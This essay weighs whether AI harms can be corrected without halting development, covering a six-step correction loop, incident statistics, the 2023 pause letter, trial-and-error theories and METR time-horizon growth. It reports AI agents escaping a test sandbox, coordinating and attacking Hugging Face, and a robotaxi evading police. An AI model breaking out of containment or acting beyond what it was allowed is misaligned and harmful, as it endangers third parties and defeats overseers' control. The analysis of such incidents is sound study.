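# Can AI harms be corrected while development continues?

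## What does correcting AI harms without a halt mean?

Some people hold that society can correct the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) as they appear, while companies keep developing it. The debate is mostly about recent systems: chatbots that answer questions, programs that generate images and text, and "agents" that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Nearly everyone agrees that these systems do some harm, but people disagree about whether corrections can keep up, and so about whether developers should at some point slow down or stop.

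Correcting AI harms without a halt means changing a product, its use or a rule because of evidence of harm, while development continues. Writers who share this idea emphasize different ways of doing it. The Washington think tank ITIF, in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), backs incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems as the alternative to a ban. Others put social scientists at the centre. Sloane observes in *AI's social sciences deficit* that technologists increasingly look to social scientists for help with harmful or biased systems, and Social Science Space's *Why Social Science?* lists risk assessment and policy recommendations among the things they can offer.

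Correcting AI harms without a halt requires two things. Experts must find the harms and propose remedies before the damage spreads widely or becomes permanent, and somebody with power must adopt those remedies in time. Good evidence that experts can do the first doesn't show that anyone will do the second. For years, American courts made bail and sentencing decisions using COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Experts did their part by documenting its inaccuracy and racial skew, and critics challenged it in court, but according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), neither the judges who heard the challenges nor anyone else halted it.

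### The six steps from harm to remedy

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose chatbot, and parents ask it how much fever syrup to give a child. The syrup comes in two strengths, one twice as concentrated as the other. The chatbot gives the right volume for the weaker syrup without asking which one the parent has, so parents with the stronger syrup give a double dose. Correcting this harm takes six steps, which together form the correction loop: detect the harm, find the cause, recommend a remedy, decide whether to adopt it, carry it out, and check the result.

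Detection depends on the people who see the children, such as doctors and poison-control staff, and on the social scientists who look for patterns in their records. One overdose looks like a tired parent's mistake, and a nurse may never ask where the parent got the dose. The company has the conversation in its logs but does not know what happened to the child. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for reports of harm on Reddit instead. They used a language model to sift 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and it flagged about 575,000 as concerning AI harms. They say this cuts detection from months to days. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, grief among users who had grown attached to it showed up in the data within days. But when the researchers checked a sample, about three in ten of the posts the model had accepted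 were not about AI harms. Reddit's users are also younger, more male, more American and better educated than the public. And parents who do not know that a dose was wrong will not post about it.

The company's engineers do most of the work of finding the cause, because they can inspect the model and its logs, while outsiders can only put questions to it. If the engineers misidentify the cause, they will repair the wrong thing. The model may have learned from leaflets for the weaker syrup, its training may have rewarded quick answers over asking the user questions, a search tool may have fetched the wrong page, or all of these may have happened at once. According to *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), a harm can arise from interactions between technical safeguards, business strategy and organisational incentives, so it cannot always be traced to a single component or decision.

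Next, somebody recommends a remedy. Clinicians might want the chatbot to refuse all questions about doses. A social scientist who has interviewed parents might object that refusal will send parents to a worse source, and propose that the chatbot ask for the strength printed on the bottle. Both proposals are sensible, but they conflict, which delays the remedy. A recommendation can also be too vague to implement, or reach only people who have no say over the product.

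The company's managers then decide whether to make the correction, or a regulator or court can decide if it has the legal authority. Managers may judge that an extra question annoys too many customers. A regulator with power over medical devices may find that a general-purpose chatbot does not count as one.

Engineers then have to carry out the decision. Their fix may work in English but not in Spanish, or miss an older version of the model that still runs inside another firm's app. Outsiders often have to trust the company's account of the fix. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-app company, to delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. The proof of deletion was the company's own sworn statement, and as Perez points out, an outside observer cannot readily confirm that a model is gone.

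To check the result, researchers or the regulator compare overdoses before and after the change. They need a count from before the change, which may not exist. If the company has also replaced the whole model in the meantime, either the change or the new model could explain a fall in overdoses. Checking a rule is harder than checking a product because, according to *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a rule's main effects may appear long after it comes into force. Meanwhile, companies adapt to it, often in ways that move a risk elsewhere without removing it.

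The correction lag is the time from the first double dose until the fix takes effect. Every step before the check lengthens this lag, and without the check nobody can tell whether the lag has ended.

### Recommending and deciding

An outside researcher with good data can detect, test, recommend and check without anyone's permission, but cannot decide. Discussions of AI harm often overlook this limit and treat a well-founded report as most of a remedy.

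Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, has the best figures on who does decide. Two language models from rival companies independently coded 1,400 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and Perez settled their disagreements by rules fixed beforehand. AI was central to the harm in 1,213 of these incidents. In 972 of those, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was going on. This is not a failure rate for correction, because the study doesn't count a patch that arrives a week later as a stop, and the database will contain few problems that were corrected without attracting notice.

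In 340 of those 972 cases, somebody could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had put one in place. The gap was legal or institutional in 506 of these, meaning that the technical means existed but no one had the authority to require their use. The figure of 506 depends on how Perez coded deepfakes and similar content on platforms, which he counted as legal gaps. A reader who doubts that platforms can screen such material reliably would count many of these cases as technical gaps instead. The gap in the dosing chatbot case may well have been technical too. Among physical harms, the gap was technical in 51 of 64 cases, and 18 of those 51 involved chatbots and other conversational systems, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice. Even a regulator with full powers may have no technical fix to require for such harms.

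In the 241 incidents where something stopped the system, the most common cause was a company's own decision (76 cases), followed by an agency or executive order (58), a court (41), a platform or cloud provider (34) and an automatic cutoff inside the system (32). Researchers' evidence may have informed some of these decisions, but researchers did not make them. In *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023), the research institute Data & Society starts from the same fact to argue for binding rules. It objects to letting the industry set its own benchmarks and wants government to enact rules with real enforcement.

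### From uninterrupted development to a halt

People who argue about "stopping AI" often mean different things by it. Most of their views fit one of five positions, ordered here from least to most restraint on the growth of AI capabilities.

| Position | What happens to development |
|---|---|
| Uninterrupted development | Companies build and release more capable systems as fast as they can. Corrections happen alongside and do not alter the schedule. |
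| Iterative deployment | Companies release successive systems, learn from their use and fix what goes wrong. |
| Pacing | Companies or governments deliberately slow the growth of capabilities without stopping it. |
| Conditional pause | Development runs until it crosses a threshold that the parties set in advance, then stops until developers show that their safeguards are adequate. |
| Halt (or pause) | Developers stop training or releasing more capable systems, for a time or for good. |

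Withdrawing a product is not a halt in this sense. If the company takes its chatbot offline for a month to repair the dosing answers, it has made a drastic correction but can keep training its next model. Perez describes a larger example. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models from all customers after a US export-control order. By 1 July it had restored access, with a new filter against the method of bypassing safeguards that the government had cited. The order restricted access to those models but did not forbid Anthropic to train others.

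Correcting AI harms during development is compatible with every position in the table except a halt, including a conditional pause until its threshold is reached. People who believe in correction therefore need not favour full speed. The economist Joshua Gans, who prefers small-scale experiments to a pause, belongs near iterative deployment, while the heads of the leading AI companies who endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 belong under pacing. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a state that wants to steer or slow AI needs largely the same infrastructure as one that wants to halt it, beginning with the ability to monitor training within its borders.

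### The open letter of March 2023

The dispute took its present shape in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public, verifiable and joined by every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter specified that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. Much of the rest of it dealt with ways to correct harms, such as new regulators,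 legal liability, watermarks on synthetic media and public money for safety research.

Tens of thousands of people signed the letter calling for a six-month halt, but many did not want exactly what it asked for. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 people, mostly early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month halt, and Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". The interviewees wanted to give cautious companies cover, prod regulators and draw public attention. All of them thought AI was moving too fast, but they had no common proposal for what to do about it. One wanted outsiders to be able to scrutinise training data, while others mentioned controls like those on nuclear weapons. The sample is tiny and consists of people who answered an email, but it is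 enough to show that signing the letter did not necessarily mean supporting a halt.

Bengio, a leading signatory, argued in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that societies take time to adapt and that laws and regulatory frameworks take time to put in place. On this view, correction lags because decision-makers move more slowly than AI developers.

The critics had little in common, to judge by Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023), and the big companies barely responded. The reply most relevant to correction came from Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. In Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, Luccioni called the letter "essentially misdirection" because it drew attention to hypothetical powers and away from "the harms here and now". Luccioni proposed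 requiring more transparency about training data and capabilities, or legislating on where and when people may use the models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who had written an early critique of large language models, focused on accountability in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They wrote that builders should answer for what their systems produce and that the people whom AI affects most should have a say.

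The letter's supporters could not easily answer the critics' point that a halt on training bigger models would have done nothing about GPT-4, which was already on sale. But Luccioni's remedy needs a legislature, and Bengio worried about how long legislatures take. Neither side expected the companies to correct themselves unprompted, and no halt followed the letter.

### Five kinds of harm

People disagreed partly because they had different harms in mind, and the correction loop works better for some of those harms than for others.

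The dosing chatbot is a faulty product because it is bad at what people use it for. Such faults leave traces, and there is usually a company that can fix them. They are also common. Rowe and colleagues labeled 16% of the Reddit posts they studied as false or inaccurate output, though the most frequent label by far, at 45%, was plain user frustration.

AI products can harm users even when they work as intended. People may come to depend on a companion chatbot they enjoy talking to, then feel distress when its developer changes or retires it. About 8,500 of the Reddit posts described this kind of grief. The harm comes partly from the feature people like, so the remedy is less obvious than fixing a bug.

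Effects on work and institutions include lost jobs, unfair hiring software, declining trust in news and the concentration of power in a few firms. No single product is responsible for these effects, and individuals seldom see their full extent. Rowe and colleagues found too few Reddit posts on the centralisation of power to give it a category, but this reflects what Reddit users discuss more than how much power is being centralised. Most of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed were worried about jobs.

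Misuse means using a working system to do harm, for instance by faking intimate images or cloning a voice for a ransom call. The person doing this is an adversary who will look for a way around each correction.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who run it and they cannot reliably stop it. It was the most disputed item in the 2023 letter. Janet Haven argued in a statement for the US Senate that policy should rest on harms affecting people today, because hypothetical threats are "unprovable and unfalsifiable". Among the 1,213 incidents, which run only to May 2026, Perez found just two cases of a system resisting interruption, one of them a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022. But in July 2026, during a test of cyber skills, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate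 and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and shut it down without knowing who was behind it. According to Perez, OpenAI took another four days to work out that the attackers were its own agents.

Haven's standard and the correction loop both require evidence of harm before anyone acts. The July escape provided some, and the harm was bearable. Benjamin Rosman, one of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, doubted that this evidence would always come with bearable harm. Rosman said developers normally try things, see what goes wrong and revise, but with AI there is a possible future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right".

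## Why might correction work better than a halt?

Before the AI debate, scholars of technology in the 1980s argued for correcting the harms of nuclear power, chemicals and genetic engineering as they appeared. They reasoned that people are bad at predicting what a new technology will do. If nobody can foresee the harms, a rule written in advance will probably target the wrong ones, and people may know little more after a halt than they did before it.

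### Choosing what people can still change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily, but they do not yet know what it will do to society. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive. In 1900 a government could easily have restricted cars, but nobody could have shown it the smog, road deaths and suburbs that cars would bring.

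Some writers on AI take the dilemma as a reason to give up on correction after the fact. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) argues that by the time anyone formally identifies a fault, developers have moved on through several generations of models, and it calls for checks that can block a release beforehand. Collingridge concluded instead that decision-makers should prefer choices they can reverse, because they often cannot even list the possible outcomes. A check before release has the same limitation, since it catches only what its designers thought to look for. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, if the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and if fixing it costs little. For example, an electricity company unsure of future demand should build small plants one at a time, even if one giant plant promises cheaper power,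 because it can stop building if demand turns out to be low.

This remedy supports correction only if the technology stays correctable. Collingridge thought technologies become hard to change when other systems come to depend on them, when no competitor dares to stop first, and when projects take many years to finish. AI companies certainly have competitors, but AI is mixed on the other two counts. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it in a day, but nobody can recall a model whose weights (the numbers that define it) thousands of people have downloaded. Someone who takes Collingridge seriously could therefore oppose a halt and still want to restrict downloadable models.

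### Trial and error against proof of safety

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued against the rule that nobody may try a thing until they have shown it to be safe. He held that the same thing usually brings both safety and danger. A vaccine protects most people and injures a few, and a regulator who blocks it will hear about the injuries this prevented but not about the people who caught the disease. People also find out what is safe largely by trying things, so a ban on unproven trials keeps them from getting the proof. Wildavsky accepted precautions against dangers that people understand and know how to prevent. For other dangers, he thought a society should keep money, knowledge and skill in reserve to deal with whatever goes wrong.

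US policy on encryption shows how restricting a technology can threaten its benefits. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once imposed export controls on encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Officials feared that criminals would communicate in ways the police couldn't intercept. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The officials' fear was reasonable, but if the restrictions had lasted, they might also have prevented much of the online economy.

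The philosopher Robert Goodin had already objected to relying on trial and error in *No Moral Nukes* (1980). He wrote that it suits a technology only if its errors are small and people can recognise and correct them at once. A reactor can fail on a huge scale, and leaking waste may cause cancers that doctors notice decades later. Wildavsky quoted Goodin and replied that demanding guarantees also has victims, whom nobody counts. But a society can survive the late arrival of many medicines, while some accidents may be too big to learn from. Wildavsky's reply is therefore a good answer to anyone who wants no errors at all, but a weaker one to Goodin, who objected to the size of the errors and the delay in seeing them.

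### Trial and error within limits

Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse tried to answer that objection in *Averting Catastrophe* (1986). They studied how the United States had handled toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, ozone depletion and the greenhouse effect, and asked why the feared disasters had mostly not happened. They concluded that regulators and scientists had developed, without planning to, a strategy of trial and error within protective limits, and that others could use it deliberately.

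People set limits on these technologies before they fully understood the risks. Nuclear engineers put reactors inside containment buildings to protect the public if a reactor failed. Biologists who moved genes between organisms worked in sealed laboratories with bacteria too weak to survive outside, and federal guidelines prohibited the most dangerous experiments. The government banned most aerosol sprays containing the gases suspected of destroying ozone before scientists had settled the question. Where people were unsure, they were supposed to err on the side of caution. They also tested the worst risks instead of waiting for accidents, and they changed the limits as they learned more. Officials loosened the rules on gene experiments as evidence of safety came in, and nuclear regulators tightened theirs after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

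One of these limits was a halt. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain gene experiments until they had worked out how to do them safely, and they resumed under new rules. So this version of the case for correction is compatible with a short, narrow halt that has a definite purpose. It is an argument against a long halt that people impose because they cannot yet prove safety.

Morone and Woodhouse picked technologies that had not yet produced a catastrophe, which makes it hard to separate good strategy from good luck. The limits on these technologies also worked partly because engineers could describe the worst case. For example, they knew roughly how much pressure a containment building had to withstand. AI developers have isolated test environments, but OpenAI's agents escaped theirs in July 2026. A defender of the strategy could answer that the damage was tolerable and that engineers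 can build better test environments. Whether they can make them secure enough depends on how much more capable the next agents are.

### Releasing AI in steps

OpenAI made trial and error a company doctrine, which it calls iterative deployment. It was more cautious in 2019, when it released its GPT-2 language model in stages over nine months, largely because it feared people would use it to mass-produce disinformation. Experience with later models changed the company's view of the dangers. In *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022), it reported that actual misuse included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play, neither of which had been its main worry.

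In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that introducing AI in small steps gives people and governments time to adjust, and gives developers many chances to get it right instead of one. OpenAI restated this position in *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025). It no longer expected a single leap to human-level AI and instead expected a series of steadily more useful systems, where work on each one would help make the next one safe.

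The claim that people learn about harms mainly from use has independent support. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that AI companions and the delusions some users develop with flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened. They also note that the 2021 predictions of Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster, were strikingly accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects.

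But OpenAI both runs the experiment and sells the product. Its users did not volunteer as test subjects, and competition may push it to release the next system before anyone has learned from the last. Iterative deployment is also a reason to release models, but it may not be a reason to oppose a halt. The halt that the 2023 open letter asked for would have left GPT-4 on sale, with all its users still finding faults. Iterative deployment counts against a halt only if the important lessons must come from newer and more capable models. Economists who model learning about dangerous technologies treat whether this is true as a central question.

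### What safety researchers lose

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, has claimed that correction works better than a halt. Engineers make complicated systems safe by watching what they do, choosing a fix and trying again. If a halt freezes models at the level of GPT-4, researchers can test their ideas only on models that, in Belrose's view, already behave fairly well. Belrose compares this to the years before 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and worked mostly on theory. Little of that theory proved useful. Progress came after large language models arrived, for example with training methods that use people's ratings of a model's answers.

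Belrose also expects a halt to make the eventual restart more dangerous. Most proposals would stop the training of new models but not the improvement of computer chips. By Belrose's figures, the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. When a ten-year halt ended, developers would therefore get sixteen times as much computing per dollar, and AI could advance too fast for anyone to correct it. Meanwhile, research would move to countries with looser rules or continue in secret.

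The chip argument is much stronger against a long halt than a short one. At the same rate, six months would add only about 15%, although better training methods discovered in the meantime would increase that. The comparison with the years before 2020 is also not quite fair, because researchers in a halt today would still have today's models to study, which they are far from understanding.

The agents that escaped in July 2026 are stronger evidence for Belrose's point about feedback, since nobody could have learned how hundreds of capable agents coordinate a break-out by studying GPT-4. But the incident also counts against Belrose's optimism, because safety methods that worked fairly well on GPT-4 did not stop newer models from attacking another company. Belrose accepts that feedback helps only if progress is gradual, and thinks almost all of the catastrophic risk comes from sudden jumps.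 People who favour a halt often fear the same jumps, but doubt that continued development will avoid them.

### Does society have time?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. A more capable model affects few people until companies build products from it, customers adopt them and organisations rearrange their work. These stages are slow, and each gives people a chance to intervene. For this reason, they write in the 2025 guide, "we don't have to fret as much about the speed of capability development".

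Most of the correction would fall to the companies that build and use AI. Kapoor and Narayanan, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), write that market forces will often give companies enough reason to prevent accidents and that regulation should fill the gaps. They also suggest borrowing tools from other branches of engineering, such as automatic cut-offs, strict limits on what a system may access, and designs that let people reverse its actions. Collingridge, too, favoured technology choices that could be reversed.

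For catastrophic risks, they put resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, ahead of prevention. Their main example is computer security. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, people defended against them successfully by rewarding those who reported flaws, improving browsers and installing patches faster, without restricting access to computers. Tools that find software flaws far faster than any human have been free for years, and defenders came to rely on them. Restricting AI models looks fragile by comparison. Countries can limit nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get, but AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best.

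The journalist Derek Thompson objected that cars never "transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". An AI that improves AI might, and it could then advance faster than laws and governments can respond. In their May 2026 reply, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt technology, which they do slowly. Slow adoption therefore gives workers and employers time to adjust, but it does much less to protect a hospital with weak computer security. The hospital needs the resilience they recommend, and they admit that governments have done little to build it. The US federal government had not acted even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as audits and transparency rules. This is hard to reconcile with Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, where the answer to how prepared the world is for catastrophic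 risks was "We have work to do but we're on track".

Their position on AI that automates AI research has shifted. In the 2025 guide they held that it would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" some break with the past occurs, such as self-improving AI. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research group that will track progress towards automated AI research. Their first tests suggested that AI agents could not yet do open-ended research, since expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote, but they acknowledged rapid progress on tasks with checkable answers. They also allowed that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", though they meant limits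 on the use of AI, not on its development. These revisions make their argument more testable, because they have named in advance the kind of evidence that should make them reconsider, which is AI sharply speeding up its own development.

### Existing law and the price of waiting

A week after the 2023 open letter, Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole replied in the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*. They argued that governments already had much of what they needed to correct AI harms. Civil rights law, consumer protection, product recalls and the courts all apply to AI, and lawmakers could add new tools as "actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise". They said a halt would delay benefits such as cheaper energy and earlier detection of strokes and cancers. It would also help rivals who ignored it, as the Soviet Union had ignored a treaty against biological weapons.

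Their medical examples don't apply to the halt proposed in the letter, which would not have stopped a hospital from developing a program that detects strokes. The examples would be a stronger objection to a longer or broader halt. Their confidence in existing law also seems too high, given the many legal and institutional gaps that Perez found. They could fairly answer that a gap in the law is a reason to pass a new law, not to stop research. But correction would then have to wait for the legislature, which was Bengio's worry.

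If some developers slow down and others do not, the cautious ones lose influence over the technology. This point is harder to dismiss, and it applies to pacing as well as to a halt. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow the growth of frontier AI and asked democracies to coordinate the effort (Parekh, 2026). By the end of the month, TIME had published Kumar's *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026). How much this loss of influence matters depends on how far ahead the cautious developers are and whether the others would join them.

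### The premises

The arguments for correction differ in what they emphasise, but they rely on much the same premises:

1. People notice early failures.
2. Early failures are small.
3. Early failures teach people how to prevent later and larger ones.
4. Somebody has the power to act on the lesson, and does so before the harm spreads.
5. People can undo the harm, or repair most of it.

OpenAI and Belrose rely most on the idea that early failures are informative. Kapoor and Narayanan rely more on someone acting in the time that slow adoption provides. Collingridge did not assume that people could undo harm, and advised them to choose technologies that would make this possible.

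Most of these are matters of fact, though some are harder to check. Researchers can measure how long a fault went unnoticed, and lawyers can find out who has the authority to order a fix. Whether failures will stay small is a prediction, and a long run of small failures doesn't rule out a large one, particularly if the systems keep changing. The past record of companies and governments is evidence of whether they will act, but they can also choose to act differently. A bad record is a reason to doubt that correction will work, but it is also a reason to reform the people and institutions responsible. Whether a harm has been repaired is partly a value judgement, because people disagree about whether money makes up for a lost job or a false arrest.

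Who should bear the burden of proof also depends on values. The open letter placed it on developers, while Orrell, Thierer and Meserole wanted governments to wait for actual problems. Better evidence would show how often each rule leads to a mistake, but a society would still have to decide how many useful inventions it should delay to avoid one disaster.

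## How quickly must a correction arrive?

A correction can be right and still come too late, because the harm may grow while people work on the remedy. How much it grows depends on how long the correction takes to arrive and how fast the technology, or its use, is growing.

### Growth during the lag

If a quantity doubles every D months and a correction takes effect L months after the first harm, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) in the meantime. For example, if it doubles every six months and the correction takes a year, it doubles twice and ends up four times as large.

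The best-known doubling time for AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The number of people using an AI product usually grows more slowly. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. At that rate, the number of users doubles roughly every 19 months.

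| Correction lag | Growth in time horizons | Growth in Gemini's users |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 years | 1,000 times | 3.6 times |

If a fault in the Gemini app hurt the same share of users every month, the monthly harm would be about one and a half times as large after a year without a correction. The total for the year would be about 15 times the initial monthly harm, compared with 12 times if the number of users had stayed the same. A harm that grew as fast as time horizons would add up to about 47 times the initial monthly harm over the same year.

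The formula also implies that a correction must take effect within D months if people will tolerate a doubling of the harm but no more. That is 19 months for a harm that grows with the number of Gemini users, and 3.6 months for one that grows with time horizons. Legislatures can sometimes pass a law in 19 months, but hardly ever in 3.6.

Over long lags, the answer depends heavily on the doubling time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated a doubling time of about seven months in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's original paper on time horizons. At that rate, a three-year lag gives a factor of 35 instead of 1,000. A later analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, found that growth had sped up from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026 the pace was still tenfold. Nobody knows whether it will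 hold for another three years, so the factor of 1,000 is an extrapolation and much less certain than the figure for two months.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks, and records how long they take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that software can check. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a human needs, and uses it to find the task length at which that chance is 50%.

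The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes people, and models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

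Measurement has become harder because the tasks have been getting too easy for the models. In March 2026 METR (2026) had about 230 tasks, none of them longer than 30 hours. When a model succeeds at nearly all of them, its results contain little evidence about where it would start to fail. For example, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a forecaster who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Longer tasks would help, but timing two specialists on each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of their work. METR did add longer tasks for its November report, but most of the human times for them are estimates, as Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

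Work that needs judgement is harder still to measure, because software cannot score it. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving at this too. METR rated the best performance a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But staff opinions on a few tasks are not enough to calculate a doubling time.

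The lag formula needs only the doubling time, which is more reliable than the horizons. If METR had overestimated the length of every task by half, all the horizons would be too long, but they would still double at the same rate. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowed for errors in the human times and for people who had failed at a task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% error in the doubling time would put the growth over a one-year lag between 8-fold and 13-fold. The doubling time could be off by more if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not rule out.

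Equal growth in the time horizon does not always mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For AI, tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond half an hour the difficulty rose steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

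### Why a time horizon is not a measure of harm

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security. When METR applied the same method to other kinds of tasks, horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen (METR, 2026). The research group Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results.

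Horizons also look much shorter on everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Shorter horizons could still grow at the same rate, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would suggest. If that is true of everyday work in general, there is more time to correct harms than the 3.6-month figure implies. Part of the slow growth could be due to employees giving better models messier work.

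Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure harm. A successor to the chatbot that gave the wrong dose of fever syrup might write programs that take people ten times as long, but that would not make it ten times as dangerous. It might even be safer, if it asks which syrup the parent has. The number of overdoses depends on how many parents ask, how often the chatbot is wrong and how many parents trust it. For this kind of harm, the number of users is a much better guide than the time horizon.

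Capability matters more for misuse and loss of control. A model that can do a day of a security specialist's work could do the same work for a criminal, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked another company without any criminal asking them to. But the harm also depends on who has access to the model and how well the targets have protected themselves, and defenders can use capable models too. A model that can complete tasks ten times as long might therefore cause no extra harm, or it might make a new kind of attack possible.

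For capability, the growth factor is more useful for estimating how outdated a correction will be when it arrives. Suppose researchers study agents with a three-hour horizon and recommend a rule for containing them. If the rule takes effect a year later, it will apply to agents with a horizon of about 30 hours. It may still work, but the evidence behind it will come from much weaker systems.

### When slowing down helps

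Slower growth makes correction easier only if the lag stays the same, so that fewer doublings occur within it. Slowing a technology can lengthen the lag, depending on how people find out about the harm. They may find out by using or scaling up the technology (learning by doing), or as time passes without scaling it up (learning by waiting).

If a fault is so rare that nobody notices it until an app has ten times as many users, slower growth delays the harm but does not reduce the number of people it reaches. The app must still grow tenfold before anyone sees the fault, whether the number of users doubles every four months or every four years. Slower growth helps a great deal when a problem takes a fixed time to appear or correct. If a side effect appears only after two years of use, or a law takes two years to pass, fewer people will be using the app when the two years are over.

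It also matters whether people can undo the harm, as a simple example shows. Suppose schools are considering an AI tutor that has an 80% chance of helping pupils and a 20% chance of harming their education. If every school used it, the benefit would be worth £10 million a year, while the harm would have a net cost of £30 million a year. The example covers two years, and one year of use in every school is enough to reveal whether the tutor helps or harms.

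If the schools adopt the tutor now and can drop it after a bad first year, the expected value is 0.8 × (10 + 10) − 0.2 × 30 = 10. They could instead wait a year while researchers test the tutor, and adopt it only if the tests find that it helps. If the tests are reliable, waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so adopting now is better.

Next, suppose the schools cannot go back because they have dismissed staff and thrown out the old teaching materials. A harmful tutor then causes a loss of 30 in the second year as well, so adopting now is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4. Waiting is still worth 8, so it is now the better choice.

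| | Schools can drop the tutor | Schools cannot go back |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 10 | 4 |
| Wait, with reliable tests | 8 | 8 |
| Wait, with tests that reveal nothing | 2 | 2 |

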